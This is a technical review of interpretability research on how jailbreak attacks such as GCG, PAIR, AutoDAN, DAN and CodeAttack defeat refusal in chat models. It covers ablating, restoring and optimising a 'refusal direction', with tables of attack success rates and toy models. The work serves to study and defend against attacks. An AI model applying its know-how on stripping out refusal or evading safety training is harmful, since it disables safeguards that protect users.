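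Some of the averages may come from only a few prompts. When Yu and colleagues later tested defences on a partly different set of 400 requests, AutoDAN succeeded against the unmodified Llama-3-8B about 2% of the time. At that rate, AutoDAN's mean shift in this model would come from about eight prompts. Yu and colleagues also left failed attacks out of the comparison. If failed suffixes move the activations just as far along $-\hat r$, the movement can't explain why others succeed. Their separate restoration experiment tests causation more directly.

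Finally, the measurement covers only the last token of the user's turn, but an attack can also take effect while the model is writing its answer.

### A component that many attacks share

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared attacks with each other. They tested 25 types of attack and 352 harmful requests on two Vicuna models, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat and MPT-7B-Chat. For each type that worked well, they computed the mean shift in a middle layer's activations at the end of the instruction, much as Yu and colleagues did. The cosine similarities between the shifts of different types were all positive, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The shift for Wikipedia-style requests was somewhat less similar to the rest.

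If each shift is the sum of a component common to all attacks and an unrelated component of its own, a cosine of 0.5 means that the common component accounts for half the squared length. At least part of the other half depends on the attack type, since prompts of the same type formed clear clusters in the principal component plots. Even prompts with GCG suffixes formed a cluster, though each suffix was different and none made sense to a reader.

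The common component affects behaviour. Ball and colleagues took attack prompts that had succeeded and subtracted the shift of one attack type from the activations at every token. For every shift and model, this cut the average success rate across attack types from 100% to below 14%, and often to zero. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 57–71%. Adding the shifts to plain harmful requests made the models comply in 27–93% of cases, compared with 0–19% for a random vector.

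These edits used whole shifts, so they don't show that the common component is the refusal feature. To test one candidate for that component, Ball and colleagues subtracted the average activation on harmless questions from the average on harmful ones, both taken at the tag that closes the instruction. They called the result a harmfulness vector, though the refusal feature is computed in nearly the same way. Successful attacks lowered the activation's cosine similarity with this vector in most models, though much less in MPT-7B-Chat.

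The size of the fall did not match how often the attack succeeded. Prompts that hid the request among poetry tasks produced some of the largest falls, yet they succeeded only 33% of the time in Vicuna-13B. A persona template produced a smaller fall in Qwen1.5-14B and succeeded 97% of the time. Ball and colleagues suggest that attacks may also succeed in other ways. But they measured the falls only on successful prompts, which weakens the comparison, because an attack type that rarely works could still show a large fall.

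*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for the refusal direction, extracted by the method of Arditi and colleagues. It describes a "marked decline" in the cosine between that direction and the last-token activation when the prompt contains an attack, but gives no values in the text. This cosine is the refusal coordinate divided by the length of the whole activation, so it can fall even if the attack doesn't reduce the coordinate. For example, if the coordinate stays at 6 while the length grows from 20 to 30, the cosine falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

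Xie and colleagues conclude that removing the refusal feature can simulate the worst-case impact of an attack, and they base a training method, DeepRefusal, on that idea. The decline in the refusal feature under attack can support the view that attacks and removal change the model in the same way, but it doesn't show whether some other change would be worse.

### Attacks that leave refusal components active

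If attacks work by ablation, the parts of the model that write the refusal signal should write it more weakly, or something should cancel their output. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined those parts in five Llama and Vicuna models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Attention in each layer is split into parallel units called heads, and each head adds its own vector to the residual stream. The model converts the final activation into a score for every possible next token, so one can calculate how much a head's vector directly raises the score of "Sorry" relative to "Sure".

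He et al. identified the attention heads that contribute most to refusal on harmful prompts and to affirmation on harmless ones. They then measured both heads under GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and four other attacks: GPTFuzz mutates handwritten templates, DeepInception uses nested fiction, ReNeLLM rewrites a request and embeds it in a task, and CodeChameleon recasts the request as code completion. A value of 1 means that the refusal head is as active as it is on plain harmful prompts, or that the affirmation head is as active as it is on harmless ones.

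| Prompt | Refusal head, Llama-2-7B | Affirmation head, Llama-2-7B | Refusal head, Llama-3-8B | Affirmation head, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 | −0.34 |
| Harmless | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
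| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.96 |

He and colleagues conclude that all the attacks suppress refusal components and strengthen affirmation components, but their measurements support the claim about affirmation better than the one about refusal. In Llama-2-7B, GCG and PAIR leave the refusal head essentially unchanged. In Llama-3-8B, which Yu and colleagues also studied, GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN move the refusal head only 20–40% of the way from its level on harmful requests to its level on harmless ones, while GCG and PAIR move the affirmation head more than 80% of the way. The three attacks that wrap the request in fiction or a task push the refusal head below its level on harmless requests.

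The feed-forward networks show a similar split. On harmless prompts, the one in layer 22 of Llama-2-7B contributes more to affirmation than any other. Most attacks make it behave the same way, but under AutoDAN and GPTFuzz it pushes toward refusal.

None of this rules out a fall in the refusal feature, since many heads and feed-forward networks contribute to it. But He and colleagues also trained classifiers on the whole activation at the prompt's last token, including one that used the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, as the refusal feature does. In the last layers of Llama-2-7B, prompts from DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon were still classified as harmless, while AutoDAN and PAIR prompts were classified as harmful. The AutoDAN and PAIR results are compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that attacked prompts move toward the harmless cluster, because a prompt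 can move a long way without crossing the classifier's boundary. But they are hard to reconcile with an attack that resets the feature to its harmless average.

AutoDAN also shows why measuring activations at a single token may not be enough. With some AutoDAN prompts, the model apologised and then answered the harmful request anyway. He et al. traced one example in which the refusal signal was strong over the first words of the answer and then faded. An activation measured at the end of that prompt would show refusal working normally.

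### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

The model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts used to define the refusal feature and answers nearly all the harmless ones, so subtracting the average activations can't separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by token position. A chat template adds special tokens between the user's request and the answer. At the last token of the request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, while at the last template token they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

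The template tokens also affect behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues removed them, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama-2-7B, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3-8B and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2-7B. In a further task, designed to separate a judgement of harm from a refusal, adding the harmfulness direction had the opposite effect to adding the refusal direction. This suggests that the two directions are distinct, although adding either one could cause refusals.

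*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to compare attacks. It computes the same difference of averages from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, once at the last token of the request (harmfulness) and once at the template token (refusal). In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and diverge between layers 20 and 28. The paper then measures successful prompts from three attacks: DAN, which gives the model a persona; PAIR; and CodeAttack, which hides the request in code.

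| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B: harmfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: refusal | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Suppressed | Moderate to high on both, closer to plain harmful prompts |
| PAIR | Negative, below harmless prompts | Active | Moderate to high on both |
| CodeAttack | Near harmless prompts | Near harmless prompts | Near harmless prompts on both |

The Llama pattern holds beyond the plotted layer. PAIR prompts had negative harmfulness values at nearly every layer, and CodeAttack prompts stayed near zero throughout. Chua and colleagues attribute the PAIR result to rewriting that makes a harmful request resemble educational or safety-minded text. The PAIR result does not fit their summary claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt.

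The signatures only partly carry over to Qwen. CodeAttack's signature is the same, but DAN and PAIR no longer suppress opposite directions. Chua and colleagues checked the geometry of the directions in five model families and found that the separation at the prompt varies by family and is cleanest in Llama and Gemma. They measured the attacks in only two families and left out GCG.

Token position also complicates these measurements, because the last token of the user's text in a wrapped prompt often belongs to the wrapper. A prompt that ends in code may score low on harmfulness there because the final token carries information about code, even if the model registered the harmful request earlier. Measurements during the reply are consistent with this. Over its first 32 tokens, DAN and PAIR had harmfulness values close to those for other harmful text, and CodeAttack had intermediate values.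 However, the plot shows each prompt type at the token where its value peaks, which favours high values, and a harmful answer would naturally score as harmful once the model has begun to write it.

### One mechanism or a mixed feature

Attacks can share the alignment that Yu and colleagues found and still have the different signatures that Chua and colleagues found. In a hypothetical example, each prompt has two coordinates, harmfulness and refusal. Plain harmful prompts average $(4,4)$ and harmless prompts average $(0,0)$, so the difference between them, the mixed feature, points equally along both axes. DAN lowers only refusal, moving a harmful prompt from $(4,4)$ to $(4,0)$. PAIR lowers only harmfulness, moving it to $(-1,4)$, and CodeAttack lowers both, moving it to $(0,0)$. The prompt's coordinate along the mixed feature falls from 5.7 to 2.8, 2.1 and 0, respectively. The cosines between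 these shifts and the negative of the feature are 0.71, 0.71 and 1.

Every attack in this example would pass Yu and colleagues' test by a wide margin, although DAN and PAIR are alike only in that each lowers one component of the feature. A mixed feature therefore explains why PAIR shifts can align with the negative refusal feature in Llama-3-8B while PAIR leaves the refusal direction active in Llama-3.1-8B. This leaves a weaker version of the universal claim, that attacks tend to reduce some of what distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

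A feature that mixes harmfulness and refusal could be an advantage for a developer. In the example, ablating it moves the prompt from $(4,4)$ to $(0,0)$, which removes both signals and does at least as much as any of the three attacks. But if the feature comes from a token and layer where it captures only refusal, ablation moves the prompt to $(4,0)$, which reproduces DAN's effect and leaves harmfulness unchanged. A model trained in that state could learn to refuse by relying on harmfulness, which PAIR and CodeAttack lower.

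Yu and colleagues don't specify whether the last token of the user's turn is the end of the request or a tag that closes the turn, so it is unclear which case applies. The layer matters too, because the two directions are nearly the same in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B but separate in later ones.

Mixing also doesn't explain why the model answers a PAIR prompt while its refusal direction is active. If refusal depended only on whether the activation along that direction exceeded a threshold, the model should refuse. Some other signal must outweigh it, perhaps low harmfulness or the strong affirmation that He and colleagues measured under the same attack. Removing only the refusal direction would not reproduce this mechanism.

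## Causal tests: restoring the feature during an attack

Measurements can show that an attack lowers the refusal feature, but not that the drop causes the model to comply. To test that, researchers change the feature themselves and observe what the model does. Arditi and colleagues did this with plain prompts, and Yu and colleagues with prompts that already contained a successful attack.

### Removing and adding the direction

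Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. To remove the refusal direction, they set the coordinate along it to zero at every layer and token while the model answered 100 harmful requests. To add it, they ran the model on 100 harmless instructions and added the mean-difference vector to the activations at every token, but only at the layer the vector came from. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot", and a second model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether the answer was safe.

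In Llama-3-8B, removing the direction cut refusals from 95% to 1% and safe answers from 97% to 15%. For all 13 models, Arditi and colleagues also give the log-odds that the first token of the answer begins a refusal. With the direction removed, the average on harmful prompts ranged from −4.2 in Qwen-72B (a probability of 1.4%) to −14.4 in Gemma-2B. With the direction added, the average on harmless prompts ranged from 0.13 in Llama-3-70B (barely above even odds) to 7.7 in Llama-3-8B (near certainty). These averages somewhat overstate the method's effect because they come from the 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts that Arditi and colleagues used to choose the direction, partly by requiring that adding it give log-odds above zero. The 100 test requests did not overlap with those prompts.

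Arditi and colleagues also compared projection with subtraction, the edit in Yu and colleagues' training formula. In Llama-3-8B, subtracting the mean difference at one layer reduced refusals as much as projecting to zero at all layers did. But subtraction raised the model's average loss on its own harmless answers from 0.195 to 0.441, while projection raised it only to 0.213. This damage matters less for ReFAT, which applies the edit only to harmful prompts.

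Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal", but their comparison with input attacks limits the claim that it is necessary. They edited the weights to project out the direction, then measured attack success on 159 HarmBench requests, with and without each model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The GCG figures are for suffixes optimised separately for each request, with the system prompt in place.

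| Model | Direction removed, no system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | GCG, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 79.9% | 22.6% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 61.0% | 6.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.9% | 4.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 74.8% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen-14B | 74.8% | 84.3% | 83.5% |

The default Llama-2 system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content. With this prompt, the Llama-2 models refused most requests even without the direction, so they must have some other route to refusal. GCG succeeded more often than removing the direction in all three models (36% versus 4.4% in the 70B model), so removal is not the worst case in this setting. The chat templates that Arditi and colleagues list contain no system prompt, so they probably extracted the direction without one, and removing a direction extracted with the prompt might work better. The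 prompt's wording is not the whole explanation, since the same text barely changed the results for the edited Qwen models.

The direction also exists before a model learns to refuse. In four base models, which had not yet had chat or safety training, activations on harmful prompts had a high cosine similarity with the direction taken from the corresponding chat model, and activations on harmless prompts had a low one. Arditi and colleagues infer that safety training connects refusal to an existing representation. If so, earlier layers classify the request and the coordinate transmits the result, so an attacker could interfere with either the classification or its transmission.

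### Tracing one adversarial suffix

Arditi and colleagues studied how an attack lowers the coordinate, but only for one suffix in one small model, Qwen-1.8B. They generated 100 suffixes with GCG and kept one that worked on many different requests. They then ran 128 harmful requests under three conditions: unchanged, with this suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activation's cosine with the refusal direction stayed high with the random suffix but fell to about the level of harmless prompts with the adversarial one. This comparison rules out the possibility that any added string would have the same effect. Yu and colleagues' measurements of attack shifts do not rule that out.

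The eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction on harmful prompts attend mainly to the instruction when the request has no adversarial suffix. With the suffix present, they attended to the suffix instead, and their output along the refusal direction fell sharply. The suffix therefore worked by keeping the heads from attending to the harmful text, not by cancelling a refusal signal they had already written. Any other information they would have carried forward from that text was presumably lost too.

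There is some evidence that a suffix can leave other signs of harm in place. Arditi and colleagues note that Zou and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial suffixes did not much change a direction meant to represent harmfulness. If both results hold in the same model, the suffix keeps harmfulness from triggering refusal without hiding the harmfulness. One suffix is not enough to settle this, and the suffix study includes no intervention on the attacked prompts.

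### The restoration test

Yu and colleagues did intervene on attacked prompts. They started with the successful prompts that they had used to measure attack shifts, from four attacks on three models. They ran the same requests without the attack and averaged the component along the refusal direction at each layer. Then they ran the attacked prompts again and replaced that component with the average:

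$$h'(A(x)) = h(A(x)) - \hat r\hat r^{\top}h(A(x)) + \bar r_{\text{plain}}, \qquad \bar r_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat r\hat r^{\top}h(x_i).$$

Here $A(x)$ is the attacked version of request $x$, and $\bar r_{\text{plain}}$ is the average component along $\hat r$ over the $n$ unattacked requests. The attack's text stays in the prompt, and its changes to the activation in directions orthogonal to $\hat r$ also remain. If the attack works by lowering the coordinate along $\hat r$, the model should refuse again.

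Yu and colleagues report that restoring the feature "effectively disables all attacks" in all three models, which refused again in nearly all cases. They show the drops in attack success as bars without printed values, so the remaining success rates for each attack and model are not available. How far attack success could drop also varied by model and attack. In their later tests of defences, the four attacks succeeded 64–77% of the time against unmodified Mistral-7B and 13–61% of the time against unmodified Gemma-7B. Against Llama-3-8B, GCG and PAIR succeeded 27–30% of the time, but HumanJailbreaks succeeded only 7% of the time and AutoDAN even less often, so the restoration test provides little evidence about those two attacks on that model.

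Some of the fall in attack success may have nothing to do with refusal, because almost any disturbance can break an optimised suffix. Yu and colleagues don't report how often a random edit stops the attacks. But random vectors left most of the attacks working in Ball and colleagues' experiment, so this fragility is unlikely to explain a result in which nearly all attacks fail.

Restoration could also have stopped the attacks by making the model incoherent. To check this, Yu and colleagues measured performance on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that a judge model grades out of ten.

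| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.9 | 65.5 | 7.24 | 7.07 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.9 | 58.1 | 7.02 | 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 52.0 | 51.8 | 6.60 | 6.74 |

It is unclear which edit produced these scores. According to the appendix, the restoration formula was applied to the models, but the rows are labeled "RFA", the paper's abbreviation for refusal feature ablation. The difference matters because the questions are harmless. Restoration gives a harmless question the refusal coordinate of a harmful request, which is roughly what Arditi and colleagues did to make Llama-3-8B refuse harmless instructions. These models did not score badly on MT-Bench, as they would have if they had refused its questions.

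If the label is right, the scores show that ablation doesn't harm general ability, but they don't test restoration. If the text is right, the result is more interesting than Yu and colleagues suggest. The same coordinate would then cause refusal on an attacked prompt but not on an ordinary question, so the attacked prompt must still contain some other sign of harm that the model uses. That would be good evidence that the attacks change the feature and leave other signs of harm intact. It would also have to be reconciled with the addition experiment. One possible explanation is that Arditi and colleagues edited every token, while it is unclear from the restoration formula which tokens it applies to.

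### What a successful restoration leaves open

A toy model illustrates how restoring the feature can bring back refusal even when the attack acted on a different part of the model. Let $u$ be the evidence of harm that the early layers extract from the prompt. Later layers compute the feature as $r = u - 2$, and the model refuses if $r$ exceeds 3. A harmful prompt has $u=8$ and a harmless one has $u=2$. The attack disguises the harmful request, which lowers $u$ from 8 to 2.

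Now suppose a developer trains the model to refuse even when the feature is missing, and the model learns to refuse if $r$ exceeds 3 or $u$ exceeds 5.

| Prompt and edit | $u$ | $r$ | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 6 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful, feature ablated | 8 | 0 | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmful, attacked | 2 | 0 | Answers | Answers |
| Harmful, attacked, feature restored | 2 | 6 | Refuses | Refuses |
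| Harmless | 2 | 0 | Answers | Answers |
| Harmless, feature restored | 2 | 6 | Refuses | Refuses |

Restoring $r$ to 6 brings refusal back in the original model, as Yu and colleagues observed. But the attack did not change $r$ directly, and the restored model would also refuse a harmless prompt. The retrained model withstands ablation by relying on $u$ instead. The attack lowers $u$, so it works as well as before.

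A different attack could leave $u$ at 8 and push only $r$ down to 0. Its activations would match the row for ablation, restoring $r$ would still bring back refusal, and the retrained model would resist it. The restoration test therefore gives the same result for two attacks that call for different defences. It shows that the feature mediates the attack's effect, meaning that the attack must lower $r$ to succeed, but a developer who trains on ablated activations also needs separate evidence that the attack changes nothing else.

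Which of the two versions is more realistic depends on the attack and the model. The upstream version fits cases where attention heads stop attending to the instruction, as well as the PAIR prompts that scored low on harmfulness in Llama-3.1-8B. The other version fits Zou and colleagues' finding that suffixes left the harmfulness direction unchanged.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

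Varying the refusal coordinate separately from the rest of the activation gives four conditions, and the restoration test covers three of them.

| | Coordinate from the plain prompt | Coordinate from the attacked prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Rest of the activation from the plain prompt** | Model refuses | Not reported |
| **Rest of the activation from the attacked prompt** | Model refuses (restoration) | Model answers |

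Filling the remaining cell means removing only as much of the feature as the attack removes. One runs the plain request and gives it the coordinate that its attacked version had:

$$h'(x) = h(x) - \hat r\hat r^{\top}\big(h(x) - h(A(x))\big).$$

If the model now answers, the drop in the coordinate alone is enough to defeat refusal. Ordinary ablation doesn't establish this, because it resets the coordinate to the harmless average or to zero, while an attack may lower it much less, as He and colleagues' measurements of refusal heads suggest.

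Restoring the feature can give a misleading result when the attack lowered it only partly. Suppose, as a second illustration, that a model refuses when $r - a$ exceeds 3, where $a$ is a signal in favour of complying. A plain harmful prompt has $r=6$ and $a=0$. An attack lowers $r$ only to 5 but raises $a$ to 2.5, so the difference falls to 2.5 and the model answers. Restoring $r$ to 6 raises the difference to 3.5, and the model refuses. This suggests that the attack works through the feature, but over 70% of the drop in $r - a$ came from the rise in $a$. Lowering $r$ to 5 on the plain prompt would have left the difference at 5, well above the threshold for refusal.

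Restoring the feature on harmless prompts would test whether it causes refusal regardless of what the prompt contains. If it does, successful restoration on attacked prompts doesn't show what the attack left intact. If the model still answers harmless prompts but refuses attacked ones, the attacked prompts have kept some evidence of harm. MT-Bench scores may already provide a rough control, if they were measured with the feature restored. A direct control would report the refusal rate on a set of harmless instructions beside the rate on attacked prompts.

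One could also transplant everything except the feature, by running the plain request and, at a chosen layer, replacing its activation with the attacked prompt's but keeping the plain request's refusal coordinate. The resulting activation is close to the one in the restoration test but differs in two ways. The attack's text is no longer in the prompt, so later layers can't attend to it. Each request also keeps its own refusal coordinate instead of receiving the average, which may be higher than a borderline request's coordinate ever was without the attack. If the log-odds of refusal don't change, the attack acts at that layer through the feature alone. If they fall, some other part of the change also helps the attack, even if the model still refuses. Ball and colleagues ran a similar test when they added attack shifts to plain requests, but those shifts included any change in the refusal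 coordinate.

The transplant can miss the loss of upstream evidence. In the first toy model, the original model reads only $r$, so it refuses after the transplant even though the attack has erased $u$. To predict the result of training, a developer would have to measure the upstream evidence as well, or repeat the transplant in the trained model.

### When an edit along one direction misleads

All of these tests assume that changing the coordinate along $\hat r$ changes the variable the model itself uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such an edit can change behaviour by a route the model doesn't normally use. The paper studied subspace patching, which runs a model on one prompt but replaces its coordinate along a chosen direction with the value from another prompt.

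They demonstrate the problem in a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, while the second is connected but is always zero. Patching along the sum of the first and second units' directions, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes 5, as though the patch had replaced the input, but the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output, still holds 1. The patch changes the output because the difference between the two inputs in the first unit makes the second unit nonzero.

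Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model must identify which of two people received an object. They used gradient search to find a direction inside one feed-forward network that would reverse the model's preference between the names. Patching along this direction reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7%, although patching the network's entire activation didn't reduce it at all. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the effect fell to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the corresponding removal reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A value above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name after patching.

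Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They show that the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right answer, also fails the removal test. Patching that unit from 5 into 1 gives an output of 5, but only 1.8 after the removal. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the suspect direction flipped at most 4.2% of the model's predictions. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually share a task, so one can matter without flipping the answer alone. The objection to the removal test seems right, so a fall after removal suggests an illusion but doesn't prove one.

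The refusal direction is less prone to this problem than the directions in that dispute. It lies in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. It is also computed by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, rather than by searching for a direction that changes the output. A dormant direction has the same value on both kinds of prompts, so the subtraction removes it.

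Neither reason fully protects the restoration test, because the subtraction did not include the attacked prompts. Suppose that harmful prompts differ from harmless ones by 4 units of topic, which no later layer uses, and 4 units of evidence, which the model uses to refuse. The refusal direction then points equally along both. An attack lowers the topic by 8 units, leaves the evidence at 4 and defeats refusal by some other means, such as a strong signal to comply. The coordinate along the refusal direction falls from 5.7 to 0, only because the topic changed. Restoring it adds 4 units to both, which raises the evidence to 8, twice its normal level on a harmful prompt, and that may be enough to outweigh the signal to comply. If so, the attack would appear to work by lowering the refusal feature, even though it left the evidence unchanged. Restoring only the evidence would change nothing, since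 it never fell, and the attack would still work.

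## Ranking tests: ablation against other internal changes

A restoration test compares ablation with real attacks, so it can't show whether ablation is the worst case. That requires comparing ablation with other internal changes of the same size, which Yu and colleagues do only once, in a test that ranks the refusal feature among random vectors.

### The test with 99 random vectors

For each of their three models, Yu and colleagues took the HarmBench requests that the model refused when asked directly. They ran each request 100 times, each time injecting a different vector of length 1 into the residual stream across all layers. In 99 of the runs the vector was random, and in the other it was $\hat r^{(l)}$, the refusal direction from one layer $l$. After each run they computed the safety score $z$ from their min-max objective. The "optimality" of the feature is its average rank:

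$$\mathrm{opt}\big(\hat r^{(l)}\big)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big(1+\big|\{\delta\in S(x):\; z(H_x+\delta)\ge z(H_x+\hat r^{(l)})\}\big|\Big).$$

$D$ is the set of refused requests, and $S(x)$ is the set of random vectors for request $x$. A request contributes 100 if none of its random vectors brings $z$ lower than the feature does, and 1 if all of them do. A vector with no special relation to refusal would average 50.5.

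Yu and colleagues repeated the test with the feature from each layer. They report that features from the last few layers did best and approximate the worst-case perturbation effectively. They plot the average ranks for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B as one curve per model, on an axis marked from 20 to 100, but don't give the exact values for any layer.

### Two signs in the printed formulas

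The formulas don't match the test's description in two places. The safety score is the ratio of log-probabilities discussed earlier, $\log p(y_r)/\log p(y_c)$, which falls when refusal becomes more likely. The formulas also add the feature, which should strengthen refusal, as it did in Arditi and colleagues' addition experiment.

Suppose a refusal has a log-probability of −2 and a compliant answer −10. The quotient is 0.2 and the difference is 8. If adding the feature changes these to −1 and −12, the quotient falls to 0.08 while the difference rises to 11. The feature then gets a high rank under the quotient because it made the model safer. There are four possible calculations, and two of them would produce a high rank:

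| | Feature added, as printed | Feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| **Quotient, as printed** | High rank if the feature strengthens refusal | Low rank |
| **Difference of log-probabilities** | Low rank | High rank if the feature weakens refusal |

The text around the formulas describes the calculation at the lower right, but the formulas give the one at the upper left. Yu and colleagues print the same formulas in their revised preprint and the conference version, and the paper doesn't link to any code. A high curve is consistent with both calculations, so readers can't tell from it which one produced the results.

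The sign of the feature can matter in a real model. If the score were linear, it would matter little, because reversing the direction that raises the score fastest would lower it fastest. But the model already refuses the requests in this test, and a vector that makes a firm refusal slightly firmer may not be the one that, when reversed, best overturns it.

When the quotient is near 0.2, a small change in the log-probability of the compliant answer moves it only a fifth as much as an equal change in the log-probability of the refusal. On requests the model firmly refuses, the printed score therefore mostly tracks the probability of one particular refusal and changes little when the model becomes more willing to comply.

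### How easily a direction outranks random vectors

Even if the calculation was the intended one, 99 random vectors are a weak comparison. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and a fixed direction has a standard deviation of 1/64. The largest of 99 such cosines is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, or 0.04. If the score is locally linear, the most damaging of the random vectors therefore does about 4% of the damage that the worst possible vector of the same length would do.

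A feature with cosine $c$ to the worst direction has an expected rank of $1+99\,\Phi(64c)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Cosine with the worst direction | Expected rank | Share of the worst-case damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 74 | 1% |
| 0.02 | 90 | 2% |
| 0.04 | 99.5 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 100 | 100% |

A feature with a cosine of 0.1 would almost always rank first while doing a tenth of the possible damage. It would take more than ten billion random draws on average to find a vector with a cosine that high. Gemma-7B has 3,072 dimensions, which changes these figures only slightly.

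The test is more informative where the feature ranks poorly. If a layer's feature averages 90 and behaves similarly on all requests, its cosine with the worst direction is only about 0.02. Any layer whose curve is visibly below 100 is evidence against treating that layer's feature as the worst case, at least under the linear approximation. An average of 90 could also come from a feature that ranks 100 on nine requests out of ten and 1 on the tenth.

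Yu and colleagues define the worst case as a minimum over all allowed changes, but they did not include an optimised vector, which would have been much harder to outrank. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) reports that gradient-guided activation changes disrupted safety training more than random ones did. The loss on a harmful answer also curved much more sharply along the guided direction than along a random one.

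### The edit in the test and the edit in training

The vectors in the ranking test all have length 1, but their size relative to the spread of prompts varies by layer. In Yu and colleagues' principal component plots for Llama-3-8B under GCG, the prompts spread over about a quarter of a unit in the first layer, about 8 units in layer 16 and about 160 units in the last layer. An injected vector is therefore several times the visible spread of ordinary prompts in the first layer and less than a hundredth of it in the last. In early layers, a step this large may well leave the region where a linear approximation holds. The injections may also add up from layer to layer, like the subtractions in ReFAT's training formula.

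Ablation moves the average harmful prompt by the full length of each layer's own feature, whereas the ranking test injects one layer's feature everywhere at a fixed length. So a high rank for the layer 31 feature doesn't show that ablating 25 layers, each along its own direction, comes close to the worst combined change.

The result for the last few layers also covers only a small share of the layers ReFAT edits. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, Yu and colleagues ablated the refusal feature from layer 8 to layer 32 during training. They also tried editing only the last quarter of the layers, but found that editing the last half or three quarters most often gave stable training. So the layers whose features ranked best did not work best for training when edited alone.

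Late features may do well for a reason that has little to do with the model's judgement of harm. The model computes the next token directly from the final activation, and a late feature may partly encode the words that open a refusal. Injecting it would then change the probability of those words without changing much of the earlier computation. The score $z$ measures the probability of fixed answers, so it would be very sensitive to such a change. Yu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but comparing the scores with the answers the model writes would help to check it.

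### A direction found by optimisation

A stronger comparison needs a direction found by search. *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* (2026) correctly derives mean-difference ablation as the shortest path to the boundary of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation. This makes ablation the smallest damaging change, and the search unnecessary, only if the model itself switches from refusing to answering at that boundary. The same derivation works for a random direction, because projecting any coordinate to zero is the shortest path to the plane where that coordinate is zero.

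Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, did search for a direction, using gradients, and compared it with the mean difference in seven Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They tested both directions by projection to zero at all layers and by subtraction at one layer. Averaging their attack success rates over the seven models gives the following:

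| Benchmark | Projection, mean difference | Projection, optimised | Subtraction, mean difference | Subtraction, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 72.1% | 71.9% | 65.9% | 69.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 75.6% | 75.3% | 72.6% | 72.8% |
| SORRY-Bench | 66.2% | 65.3% | 63.2% | 64.4% |

Projection changes each activation by an amount that depends on how far it extends along the direction, so the two edits can differ in size. The subtraction columns compare changes of equal size, because Wollschläger and colleagues gave the optimised direction the same norm as the mean difference and applied it at the same layer. In those columns, the optimised direction was ahead by 4 points on JailbreakBench and by about 1 point or less on the other two benchmarks.

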